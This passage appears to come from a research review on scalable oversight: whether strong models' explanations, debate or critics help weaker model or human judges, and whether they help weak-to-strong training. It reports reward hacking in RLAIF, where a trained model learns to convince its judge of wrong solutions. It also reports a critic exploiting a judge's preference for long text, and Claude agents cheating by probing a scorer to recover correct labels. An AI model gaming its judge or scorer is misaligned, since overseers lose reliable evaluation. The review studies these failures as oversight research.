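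Donoway and colleagues distinguish elicitation from teaching by how EDL per example changes as the training set grows, rather than by a fixed boundary in bits. EDL per example falls steadily with elicitation, because the first few examples produce most of the improvement. But it may rise at first with teaching, because a skill with many parts becomes useful only after the model has seen most of them. If the training answers are random, the expected EDL is zero, however long the training lasts.

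The first experiments fit the theory. *Bits That Count*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reports that a few bits from a single example can often produce much of a model's best performance when the model already has the ability. Donoway and colleagues also report that first teaching a model a skill such as multiplication cut the information needed for a later task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is good evidence that the measure responds to what a model already knows.

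Counting trained parameters gives a similar result. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to detect hidden behaviors.

EDL has limits even within training. It depends on the training method, so comparisons between tasks must use the same method. It also counts learning an answer format as absorbed information, which is why Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. Finally, it measures improvement in prediction without distinguishing understanding from a shallow pattern.

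### What a version for prompts would need

EDL covers only supervised fine-tuning, so it can't be applied directly to the explanation experiments, where an explanation in the prompt changes no parameters. Part of the calculation could still be used. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) connects learning from examples in a prompt to the same kind of coding, in which a learner predicts each new item from the earlier ones. A tester could add explained questions about one concept to the prompt one at a time, and record the answerer's loss on each answer before adding its explanation. The average loss on further questions about that concept would replace $L_{\text{test}}$.

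These further questions are essential because a leaked answer to one question doesn't help with the next. The letter of the right option among four is only 2 bits of information, yet it can raise the weaker model's accuracy to the stronger model's. A rule that counted any large gain from a few bits as elicitation would therefore mistake answer leakage for elicitation.

A harder problem is that an explanation can contain far more information than an answer label. The weaker model's surprise might drop sharply after one explanation because the text triggered an ability it already had, or because the text supplied a missing fact, such as that electrons are much lighter than protons. A version of the test for prompts would also have to measure how much of the explanation was new to the model.

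*REV* (2022) offers a starting point. It measures how much information an explanation adds about the answer, beyond a "vacuous" explanation that only combines the question and the answer into a statement. To find out what a stronger explainer adds, a tester could use the answerer's own explanation as the baseline instead. If $x$ is the question, $y$ the correct answer, $s$ the answerer's own explanation and $e$ the explainer's, the added information is the average over many questions of

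$$\log_2 p(y \mid x, s, e) - \log_2 p(y \mid x, s)$$

If the answerer gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 after its own analogy and 0.8 after also reading GPT-4's, GPT-4's analogy has added about 0.68 bits on that question. An average near zero across questions would mean that the answerer did just as well with only its own analogies. A positive average could still come from explanations that give away the answer or from the extra text, so the tester would have to exclude those explanations and add a second self-written explanation to the baseline.

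## Explanations for wrong answers

Every gain reported so far is an average over questions the stronger model can answer and questions it can't. When the stronger model is wrong, its explanation can lead the weaker model to change a right answer to a wrong one. The weaker model may be unable to tell good explanations from bad ones even when its average accuracy rises.

Suppose a test has 100 questions with two options each, and the answerer gets 60% of them right unaided. The explainer is right on 80 of them and argues for its own answer every time. The answerer follows it 90% of the time, whether or not it is right. With these invented numbers, the results might look like this:

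| Questions | Number | Right unaided | Right with explanation | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers overturned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explainer right | 80 | 48 | 72 | 28 | 4 |
| Explainer wrong | 20 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 74 | 28 | 14 |

The explanations raise the weaker model's accuracy by 14 points overall, a statistically significant gain by McNemar's test ($z = 14/\sqrt{42} = 2.2$). But on the 20 questions that the explainer gets wrong, accuracy falls from 60% to 10%. This drop doesn't show in the average because the explainer is right on the other four fifths of the questions, where following it improves accuracy.

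The answerer also stops being a check on the explainer. Before the answerer read the explanations, the explainer was right on 48 of the 56 questions where the two agreed (86%) and on 32 of the 44 where they disagreed (73%), so disagreement was weak evidence that the explainer was wrong. Afterwards, the explainer was right 80% of the time whether or not the two agreed, so disagreement no longer helped identify its errors. Pal and colleagues' models, which came to share wrong answers when they shared reasoning, may have lost some of their independence in this way.

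### Readers that accept too much

Real readers can be almost this uncritical. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), Tu, Ni and Bi tested language models as judges of whether a proposed answer is right. They showed each judge an answer either alone or with the reasoning that led to it. The table gives the results when Qwen3-8B judged its own answers. Natural Questions is a set of factual questions, and each test used 500 questions.

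| Test | Proposed answers that were right | Correct verdicts, answer only | Correct verdicts, with reasoning | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 23% | 58% | 33% | 50% | 86% |
| GSM8K | 94% | 75% | 95% | 40% | 87% |

Once the judge saw reasoning, it accepted nearly every proposed answer on both Natural Questions and GSM8K. This made its verdicts much less accurate on Natural Questions, and much more accurate on GSM8K only because nearly all the proposed answers there were right.

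Other small judges showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger judge, used the reasoning to find errors, and the share of wrong answers it accepted on Natural Questions fell from 29% to 8%. But it also rejected 44% of the right answers, up from 9%. When the reasoning came from the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1, however, every judge accepted more answers. Tu and colleagues did not let the judges write out their own reasoning before deciding, though doing so might have helped them.

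Average accuracy can also barely change when a model rejects fewer wrong answers. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models to judge proposed answers to questions about images. Adding a plausible explanation cut the share of wrong answers that the models rejected from 42% to between 29% and 30%. But the models also rejected fewer right answers, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two points. On average, they became more likely to accept any answer but no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

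Explanations with no content did not make the judges more likely to accept an answer, so the effect depended on content that supported the answer. Ordinary justifications did as much harm as arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques. An explainer can therefore make a judge accept wrong answers even if, unlike the one in Saha and colleagues' experiment, it isn't deliberately misleading.

Explanations for wrong answers can mislead people too. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked psychology students questions about science, logic and probability, then had an AI adviser argue for an answer the researchers had chosen. In one experiment, the adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, argued against the correct answer that each student had been most confident in. These conversations overturned 42% of the correct answers, compared with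 17% when students saw only a message naming the wrong option.

The students could somewhat distinguish true claims from false ones, but only where they were already confident. The first question they discussed was always one they were confident about, and when the adviser disagreed with them on it, it persuaded them 84% of the time if it was right and 57% of the time if it was wrong. On the questions they were least sure about, the adviser was no more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong. This is discouraging because people are most likely to want help with those questions.

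Experience with the adviser didn't help either unless the students learned the correct answers. Without that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded students on the next question 89% of the time, compared with 90% for one that had been right four times.

### Consultancy and debate

A second model might point out mistakes that a weak reader misses. Researchers have tested this idea by comparing consultancy with debate. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer, and a judge, who can sometimes ask questions, decides whether to believe it. In debate, the second model argues for a different answer or criticizes the first model's answer. An explanation that argues for the explainer's own answer is a form of consultancy in which the judge can't ask questions.

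In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested both arrangements on two-choice questions about science fiction stories. The arguing models could read the story, but the judges saw only the arguments and short quotations, which a program checked against the text.

| Judge | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
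| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Debate did much better than consultancy, though the consultancy scores are low partly by design. The consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always believed it would score 50%, and the model judge did little better. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made it more accurate.

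Khan and colleagues also read every case in which a human judge chose the wrong answer, which happened in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the consultant quoted the story selectively and the judge could not get the key evidence from it. In only 14% did the judge believe the consultant without any plausible evidence. An explanation can therefore mislead without containing a false statement, as the immune response analogy in Shao and colleagues' classroom test may have done.

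Because the judges couldn't read the story, it is unclear why debate helped. The debaters may have made the judges better at checking arguments, or may just have shown them more of the story. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used tasks with and without this information gap. On three of their nine tasks, only the arguing models could read a source article. On the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge had the same information as the arguing models but was usually a weaker model.

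Debate beat consultancy on every task. When an article was hidden from the judges, most did better with debate than unaided, but giving them the article worked better still. When judges could see everything, debate helped little or not at all. Most of the explanation experiments are of this second kind, because the answerer sees the whole question and lacks only knowledge or skill.

Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant argue for the answer it believed, which is closer to how an explainer normally works. It chose the right answer for 71% to 88% of the questions, depending on the type of task. The judges were equally convinced by its right and wrong choices. When an opponent argued the other side, they rejected wrong choices much more often but accepted right ones somewhat less often.

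### When a critic helps

That opponent had to disagree even when the first model was right. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal let the critic choose its side. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. The critic, another copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker judge then decides whether the solution is right. In the consultancy condition, the judge sees the same solution and a defense of it, but nothing from a critic. The judge can always see the full problem.

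The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few example grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and produce a new grid exactly. ARC-AGI-2 is unrelated to the ARC Challenge Set, which contains science questions.

The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, a measure that doesn't reward a judge for giving the same verdict every time. For each of the two verdicts, "right" and "wrong", the F1 score is

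$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{times the judge gave this verdict correctly}}{\text{times the judge gave it} + \text{times it was true}}$$

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for "right" and "wrong". Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right and the judge accepts them all. Its accuracy is 75%, but its F1 is 150/175 = 0.86 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", so its macro-F1 is only 0.43.

The table shows how many points debate added to macro-F1 compared with consultancy, with 95% confidence intervals. It also shows how often the judge did its own checking in the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed.

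| Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% | 31% |
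| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped in three of the five pairs and made no detectable difference in the other two. Where it helped, the judges accepted wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected about as many right ones as before. Accepting wrong solutions is the error that a one-sided explanation tends to cause.

Part of the first gain came from the original prompt, which told the judge to distrust the proposer's defense. This led the 35B judge to reject too many correct solutions when it had no critique to read. With simpler instructions, the judge's consultancy score rose from 0.69 to 0.77 while its debate score barely changed, so the gain shrank from 14.0 points to 7.3. The researchers didn't repeat the logic tests with simpler instructions, so those gains may also be too high.

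According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says instead of just repeating it. Both conditions held in the three pairs where debate helped. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge was when it saw only the solution, and the judge checked less when it also read what the critic said.

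The difference in problem-solving ability between a model and its judge doesn't explain why debate helped in some cases but not others. Debate helped with Qwen3.5-122B, which solved only 9 percentage points more of the programming tasks than its judge, but not with Qwen3.5-35B, which solved 13 points more than its judge.

Debate helps less when the judge is as capable as the critic, because the judge has less to learn from it. In a further test, Qwen3.5-122B replaced the 35B model as judge of the same transcripts. It scored 0.81 without a critic, and debate added only 3.3 points.

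*When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's plainer account of the same study, describes two cases that show what checking involves. In one, a program had to build a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to $s$. The proposer's program ruled out only values of $s$ below $n$, but the smallest possible sum is $2n - 1$. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked it out again, tried $n = 3$ and $s = 3$, saw that the sum had to be at least 5, and rejected the program.

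In the other case, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when $n = 0$. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, appeared to check this in a table, but the table included special handling of $n = 0$ that was not in the code. The judge then confidently dismissed the objection, which shows that a correct criticism doesn't help if the judge can't or won't test it against the problem.

In the three pairs where debate helped, one criticism provided nearly all the benefit. The judge scored about as well after reading only the solution and the critic's opening statement as after the full debate, and it gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. More text from the proposer's side did not help on the programming tasks, where adding a second consultant that defended its own solution made no detectable difference for the 35B judge and lowered Qwen3-4B's macro-F1 by 5.6 points.

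These results come from only five pairs of models, and the researchers call their explanation a hypothesis. Neither condition held in either unsuccessful pair, so the study can't show whether debate would fail if only one were missing. The three successful pairs were also the most capable ones, and general ability may account for both the critic's advantage and the judge's checking.

Another reason for caution is that, in the successful pairs, the judges that read a critic's output came within three points of the critic's own macro-F1, so they would have done about as well by adopting the critic's verdict every time.

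### Splitting the results of an explanation experiment

The same problem can affect a single explanation, such as an analogy, and a tester can check for it without running a debate. The explainer first answers every test question itself. The tester then splits the questions into those the explainer got right and those it got wrong. For each group, the tester reports the answerer's accuracy and counts the corrected and overturned answers, as in the table of invented results.

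The weaker model will change some right answers to wrong ones by chance or because the prompt changed, so the count of these changes needs a comparison too. Cai and colleagues tested judges on wrong answers that a judge had called "definitely incorrect" when it saw no explanation. The judges accepted 36% to 39% of these answers when they came with a plausible explanation, compared with 10% when the explanation was empty text. An experiment on explanations can use a blank explanation as the same kind of comparison.

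Yuan and colleagues report none of these figures, and their ARC test could not have produced useful ones. If GPT-4 is right on about 96% of such questions, it was wrong on only about ten of the 270, so each wrong answer would change a figure by about ten percentage points. GPQA would be more informative, because GPT-4 probably got many of its questions wrong. When an explainer is rarely wrong, a tester needs a much larger set of questions to find enough mistakes.

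Telling the explainer to defend wrong answers would provide more cases, but would probably overstate how well the weaker model copes with wrong explanations. Kenton and colleagues found that judges did worse when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer itself than when the researchers had assigned it one. This is probably because a strong model's real mistakes occur on harder questions, where a weaker model is also less able to notice them.

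An explainer that sees only the concept, as in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, doesn't write its analogy to support any particular answer. Whether it answers the question correctly is therefore only a rough guide to whether its analogy supports the correct answer. It could answer wrongly but explain the concept well, or answer correctly but write an analogy that suggests a different answer. A test of analogies therefore also needs annotators to rate every analogy for accuracy, rather than a sample, so that the tester can split the results by that rating as well.

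If the split shows that many right answers are overturned, the tester could add one criticism of each explanation, written by an independent copy of the explainer. Elasky and colleagues' two conditions suggest that this might work in mathematics or code, where a weak answerer can often check a disputed step. It may be unable to check one on GPQA, as Roytburg and colleagues' results for Phi-3-Mini suggest.

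A safeguard that takes less work is to record the answerer's own answer before it reads the explanation. In the invented example, the explainer was wrong on 27% of the questions where it disagreed with that first answer, and on 14% of those where it agreed. Someone who can check only some of the questions by hand should start with the disagreements.

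## Using helped answers to train the stronger model

If explanations make a weak model's answers more accurate, those answers could be better training labels for a strong model. Explanations would then be part of a weak-to-strong method, but only if three things hold:

1. The weak supervisor labels training questions more accurately with the strong model's explanations than without them.
2. The strong trainee can get past the errors that remain in the labels.
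3. After training, the trainee answers new questions better than a copy trained on unaided labels, with no explanations in either prompt.

Yuan and colleagues and Saha and colleagues tested only whether explanations make a weak model more accurate. Shi, Cheng and colleagues report in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* that strong models overfit significantly when trained on weak labels.

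Explanations could make this problem worse. Suppose the strong model would get 15 of 100 training questions wrong. Without explanations, the weak supervisor mislabels 30 questions, including 6 of those 15. With them, it mislabels only 20, but these include all 15, because the explanations supported the strong model's wrong answers. Ideally, the strong model would ignore wrong labels on questions it would already get right. It would still learn from 6 wrong labels in the unaided set and 15 in the aided set, so training on the aided labels would produce a worse model even though they are more accurate overall.

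### Background knowledge for the weak supervisor

Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, tested all three steps on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. Each item pairs a question with a proposed answer, which is right half the time, and the model has to say whether it is right. The weak supervisor was Qwen-1.8B, a small chat model from Alibaba, and the explainer was the larger Qwen-7B. The experiment went as follows:

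1. Qwen-1.8B writes up to 30 words of background knowledge for some questions. These texts only show the explainer what format to use.
2. Qwen-7B reads a few of them and writes background knowledge for a new question, without seeing the proposed answer.
3. Qwen-1.8B reads this background and labels the proposed answer as right or wrong.
4. Another copy of Qwen-7B trains on 5,000 of the labeled items.

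The table shows accuracy in percent. The debate rows come from a second experiment, in which Qwen-1.8B read arguments for and against the proposed answer.

| Help for the weak supervisor | Weak supervisor | Strong trainee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.6 | 82.6 |
| Background knowledge | 74.9 | 84.8 |
| Background knowledge, 11 labeling runs combined | 76.8 | 85.1 |
| Debate, one round | 64.2 | 81.9 |
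| Debate, two rounds | 66.2 | 82.2 |
| Debate, three rounds | 66.7 | 82.2 |

Background knowledge made the weak supervisor 7.3 points more accurate and the trainee 2.2 points more accurate. In every row, the trainee's accuracy changed in the same direction as the supervisor's relative to no help. These results are the best direct evidence that explanations for a weak supervisor can improve the model it trains, although the trainee gained less than a third as much as the supervisor.

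The effect nearly disappeared when Sang and colleagues skipped the training and put five labeled examples in the strong model's prompt instead. The strong model scored 81.9% with unaided labels and 82.1% with aided ones, a difference of about four items if the test set had 2,000 items, as in their other experiments. When each example also included a confidence score, the gain from aided labels rose to 0.7 points (83.6% to 84.3%). Choosing examples that resembled the test question raised accuracy from 81.9% to 82.7% even with unaided labels.

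This small effect is not surprising, because at the supervisor's accuracy, an average of about 1.6 of the five labels would be wrong without help and 1.3 with it. The strong model also scored almost as well with five unaided examples as after training on 5,000 of them, so it probably needed the labels mainly to see what the task was.

Sang and colleagues don't report a ceiling, so PGR can't be calculated from their results alone. A rough substitute is the 90.0% that Lang, Huang and Li (2025) got in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by training Qwen-7B on correct SciQ labels. With that ceiling, the PGR without explanations is (82.6 − 67.6)/(90.0 − 67.6) = 0.67. With explanations, it is 0.66 if the baseline is the aided supervisor and 0.77 if it is the unaided one. The trainee's improvement shows up only with the unaided baseline, which stays the same whether or not explanations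 are used.

There are no error bars either. On 2,000 items, a gain of 2.2 points is 44 items, which is significant by McNemar's test if no more than about a quarter of the answers changed between right and wrong. Two copies of one model trained on similar data likely meet that condition. But the test doesn't account for random variation between training runs. Sang and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models, and two of their tables include what should be the same unaided experiment. The smallest model scores 66.1% in one table and 68.5% in the other, and the scores of the models trained on its labels differ by 0.3 to 1.3 points between the tables. A gain of 2.2 points from one run is therefore encouraging but uncertain.

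In the GPT-2 results, more accurate labels also didn't always train a better model. Combining the labels of several small models raised label accuracy from 66.1% to 68.9%, but the largest model trained on them stayed at 68.2%. Another way of combining the labels raised their accuracy by one point, but the largest model trained on them got slightly worse.

### One model as both explainer and trainee

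In the SciQ experiment, the explainer and the trainee started as the same model, Qwen-7B, so the background knowledge contained nothing that wasn't already in the trainee's parameters. The gain still has some value, because weak-to-strong training aims to elicit what a strong model already knows. But it is unclear why the knowledge should pass through a weaker model at all.

With five unaided examples in its prompt, the strong model, Qwen-7B, was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 74.9% for the aided weak supervisor. Qwen-7B could therefore have labeled the training questions more accurately itself. Sang and colleagues did not try this, so we don't know whether the weak supervisor did anything more than pass on the strong model's answers less accurately.

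A stronger test would train copies of the same model on five sets of labels, with several runs for each:

| Source of the labels | What the comparison shows |
| --- | --- |
| Weak supervisor alone | The baseline |
| Weak supervisor with the strong model's explanations | Whether explanations improve the trainee |
| Weak supervisor with its own explanations | Whether the strong model's explanations are needed |
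| Strong model's own answers | Whether the weak supervisor contributes anything |
| Correct answers | The ceiling |

A weak supervisor might still be necessary when developers can't trust the strong model's own answers. For example, a company might want to train a model to follow its customers' wishes without knowing whether the model already does. But if that model also writes the explanations, it can influence the labels it will later be trained on. Science questions don't test this risk, because there is no obvious reason a model would favor a wrong answer about chemistry.

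### Arguments for and against an answer

In Sang and colleagues' debate experiment, one copy of Qwen-7B argued that the proposed answer was right and another argued that it was wrong. Each copy revised its argument after reading the other's, and Qwen-1.8B then judged the answer. For every number of debate rounds tested, Qwen-1.8B was less accurate than it was without help.

For a question about what organic chemistry studies, the proposed answer is hydrogen. The argument for this answer includes the point that hydrogen is the most abundant element in living organisms. The argument against it is, correctly, that organic chemistry studies compounds containing carbon. Qwen-1.8B rejected hydrogen when given no arguments but accepted it when given both.

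Sang and colleagues suggest that the debaters followed instructions poorly because they were base models, that the long prompt was too much for such a small judge, and that debate may not suit questions with objective answers. The first two explanations are plausible. The third is doubtful, because debate improved judges' verdicts in Elasky and colleagues' study on programming and logic problems, which also have objective answers. A simpler explanation is that the background knowledge didn't argue for either side, while a debate always includes an argument for the wrong answer, and Qwen-1.8B couldn't tell which argument was better.

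Lang and colleagues got better results from debate on SciQ and three other tasks, using Qwen-7B as the weak supervisor and Qwen-14B as the strong model. Two copies of the strong model debated each item for three turns. The weak supervisor trained on half of the items, with the debates in its prompt and the correct labels as targets, and then labeled the other half. In the full method, four weak supervisors each read a different debate about the same item, and the strong model trained on the average of their predictions.

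The table shows the trainee's accuracy in percent on three of the tasks. BoolQ contains yes/no questions, and CosmosQA tests commonsense reading comprehension.

| Source of the trainee's labels | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One weak supervisor, no debate | 91.5 | 88.0 | 88.2 |
| One weak supervisor with debates | 91.7 | 88.2 | 88.4 |
| Four weak supervisors, same debates | 91.8 | 88.3 | 88.4 |
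| Four weak supervisors, different debates | 92.6 | 88.7 | 88.8 |
| Correct labels | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.8 |

The full method raised the PGR from 0.44 to 0.76 on SciQ, from 0.51 to 0.69 on BoolQ and from 0.30 to 0.57 on CosmosQA. These increases look large because the accuracy gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling is small. On SciQ the gap is 3.4 points, so the increase in PGR amounts to 1.1 points of accuracy. Lang and colleagues report no error bars.

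The fourth task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer. The PGR doubled from 0.35 to 0.70, but this result is meaningless because the trainee barely beat guessing. It scored 50.2%, compared with 50% for guessing and 50.8% when trained on correct labels.

With a single weak supervisor, debates added 0.2 points on each of the three tasks in the table. Most of the improvement came from averaging four supervisors that had read different debates. The variety among the supervisors may matter more than the arguments they read. Four supervisors trained on different samples of the data, without debates, might have done as well, but Lang and colleagues did not test this. They also did not report how accurate the supervisors' labels were with debates, so it isn't clear that the debates made the supervisors more accurate.

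Debate scored higher than two one-sided alternatives, but possibly by very little. In consultancy, one copy of the strong model argued for a randomly chosen answer, and the trainee scored 91.5% on SciQ. In "market-making", it argued against the answer the weak supervisor had picked, and the trainee scored 91.6%. Lang and colleagues don't say whether these conditions also used four weak supervisors. If the conditions used only one, the comparable score for debate is 91.7%.

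The debates were not always good. In the paper's example, one debater falsely claims that electromagnets are too weak to lift heavy loads. Lang and colleagues write that the other debater convincingly points out the false claims, but that debater only repeats that electromagnets lift magnetic materials and gives no evidence.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Debates slightly lowered accuracy in one and hardly changed it in the other when there was a single weak supervisor. The supervisors' training probably explains much of the remaining difference. Lang and colleagues' weak supervisor was trained on thousands of debates with the correct answers, so it could learn which arguments to rely on and when to ignore them. Qwen-1.8B had no such training and was about a quarter of the size. Human supervisors could also practice on debates about questions with known answers,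 but that might not prepare them for questions too hard for anyone to check.

### Rewarding the strong model for convincing its supervisor

In both studies, the explainer stayed the same. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a strong model writes solutions, is rewarded according to a judge's verdicts, and gradually learns to write whatever the judge accepts. Because a written solution is also an argument for its answer, training can make wrong solutions more convincing. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task better.

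Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic prevents this. They trained a model about as capable as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on contest mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The model being trained also played the critic and wrote objections to solutions. The judge read each solution and its objections, then voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's was the remaining share.

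Without the critic, the reward kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell. Accuracy rose more slowly with the critic but stayed near its peak, which matters because developers who have no answer key can't tell when to stop training.

The peak on held-out problems was also slightly higher with the critic (74.7%) than without it (72.6%). It was 77.3% when an answer key provided the reward. Kenton and colleagues describe the critic's improvement as recovering 45% of the gap, but they measure the gap from the result without a critic. With the usual PGR, the baseline is the judge's own score, which was 66.7%, and the critic raised recovery from 0.56 to 0.76.

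This is stronger evidence than the SciQ experiment, because the models are much more capable and the researchers pooled several runs. But it is evidence that criticism helps, not that explanations do in general, because reward hacking appeared in the condition without a critic, which already included a written solution. Elasky and colleagues point out that one-sided persuasion is especially harmful in training, because accepting a wrong solution teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

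The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, its objections grew longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favored long texts. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this, though Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that it can also keep the critic from explaining a real error clearly.

### Weak-to-strong training without explanations

An explanation method also has to compete with methods that don't help the weak supervisor. In the best-known recent result, from Wen and colleagues, Claude agents reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for methods that two researchers tuned by hand. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

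The agents could have their predictions scored as often as they liked, so they partly chose methods by their test results. The 0.97 is therefore probably too high. Some agents also cheated, for example by trying out single answers to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct labels. The researchers disqualified the entries where they found cheating.

Results on new tasks are a better guide. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Their second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding.

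One of the agents' methods brought no clear improvement on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report, it had reached 0.78, not 0.97. The method asks the untrained strong model to compare two chatbot replies, using several wordings and both orders. It uses the answers to estimate which weak labels are wrong, then trains on the corrected labels. On the production data, the strong model's preferences were too slight to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of asking, such as letting the model reason first, would help.

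Like Sang and colleagues' use of background knowledge, this method draws on the strong model's knowledge to improve the labels, but it doesn't depend on a weak model's reading comprehension. The closest method that uses explanations trains the strong model to write critiques for the weak one, and it was among the hand-tuned methods. The comparison is unfair because the agents spent far more time on their methods than the two researchers spent on the critiques, but nobody has shown that explanations do better.

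Two other methods from June 2026 also give the weak model no help. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network to predict from the weak model's internal activity which of its labels are correct, and keeps only those. On general knowledge, mathematics and chess puzzles, strong models trained on those labels came close to the performance they reach with correct labels. Burns and colleagues had recovered almost nothing on chess puzzles with their smallest supervisors. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the explanations go from the weak model to the strong one. The weak model criticizes the strong model's answers, and the strong model is trained to answer as it would after reading the criticism. The weak model only has to give a useful hint, even if it can't answer the question correctly itself.

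### Whether weak models can stand in for people

The weak models represent human supervisors, so even a successful result would be useful only if people respond to explanations in roughly the same way as the models do. Studies that test AI-written analogies on human learners give some idea of whether they do.

In *LLM-Generated Personalized Analogies to Foster AI Literacy in Adult Novices*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 60 adults to study linear regression and a type of neural network using either standard course material or analogies that GPT-4 had tailored to each person's interests and knowledge. Scores on a multiple-choice quiz rose by 2.64 points with the standard material and 2.56 with the analogies, so the analogies gave no advantage. But the people who read the analogies reported grasping the concepts faster and feeling more confident about explaining them.

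Two experts also rated how well the participants explained the concepts in their own words. The analogy group's average rating for understanding rose from 1.05 to 2.81, while the comparison group's rose from 0.92 to 1.99. The analogy group also improved more in applying the concepts, but slightly less in accuracy. The paper's significance tests are unreliable, because the t-value it gives for each group's quiz gain is the mean gain with a minus sign.

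After their classroom test, in which analogies helped in biology but not in physics, Shao and colleagues ran a one-week field study with two teachers and two classes of 25. The teachers used analogies in one class and taught the other as usual. They kept 6 of GPT-4o's 13 analogies and modified three of those. The physics teacher reported that the class with analogies did nearly 20% better on a ten-question homework assignment. This is weak evidence, since there was only one class in each condition and the teachers knew which one had the analogies. The teachers also selected and corrected the analogies, while the weak models had to use whatever they received.

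People and weak models seem to have some things in common. Analogies give both small and uneven average gains, and both can accept a convincing explanation of a wrong answer. These similarities support using weak models for early tests of a method, but not for predicting how much it would help people. The students and adults in these studies were learning unfamiliar concepts, whereas a supervisor has to judge thousands of answers. None of the studies used people's answers to train a model.

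Similar average accuracy can also hide differences between human and model judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025), people and language models judged debates about claims on COVID-19 and climate change. People were right 70.1% of the time and models 69.8%. But models given human-like personas scored 78.5%, so the close match depended on how the researchers prompted the models. Even at equal accuracy, people and models might be wrong about different claims, and a strong model could learn different things from their labels.

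A direct test would give people and weak models the same explanations for the same questions, then compare which answers each group corrects and which it gets wrong as a result. Ye and Wu (2025) used a suitable design in *Can LLMs Teach Human Learners to Understand Concepts Through Analogies?*, where simulated and real learners studied AI-written analogies and then answered multiple-choice questions. They report better comprehension, but an improvement in both groups would not be enough to show that simulated learners can replace real ones. The explanations would also have to mislead both groups on the same questions.
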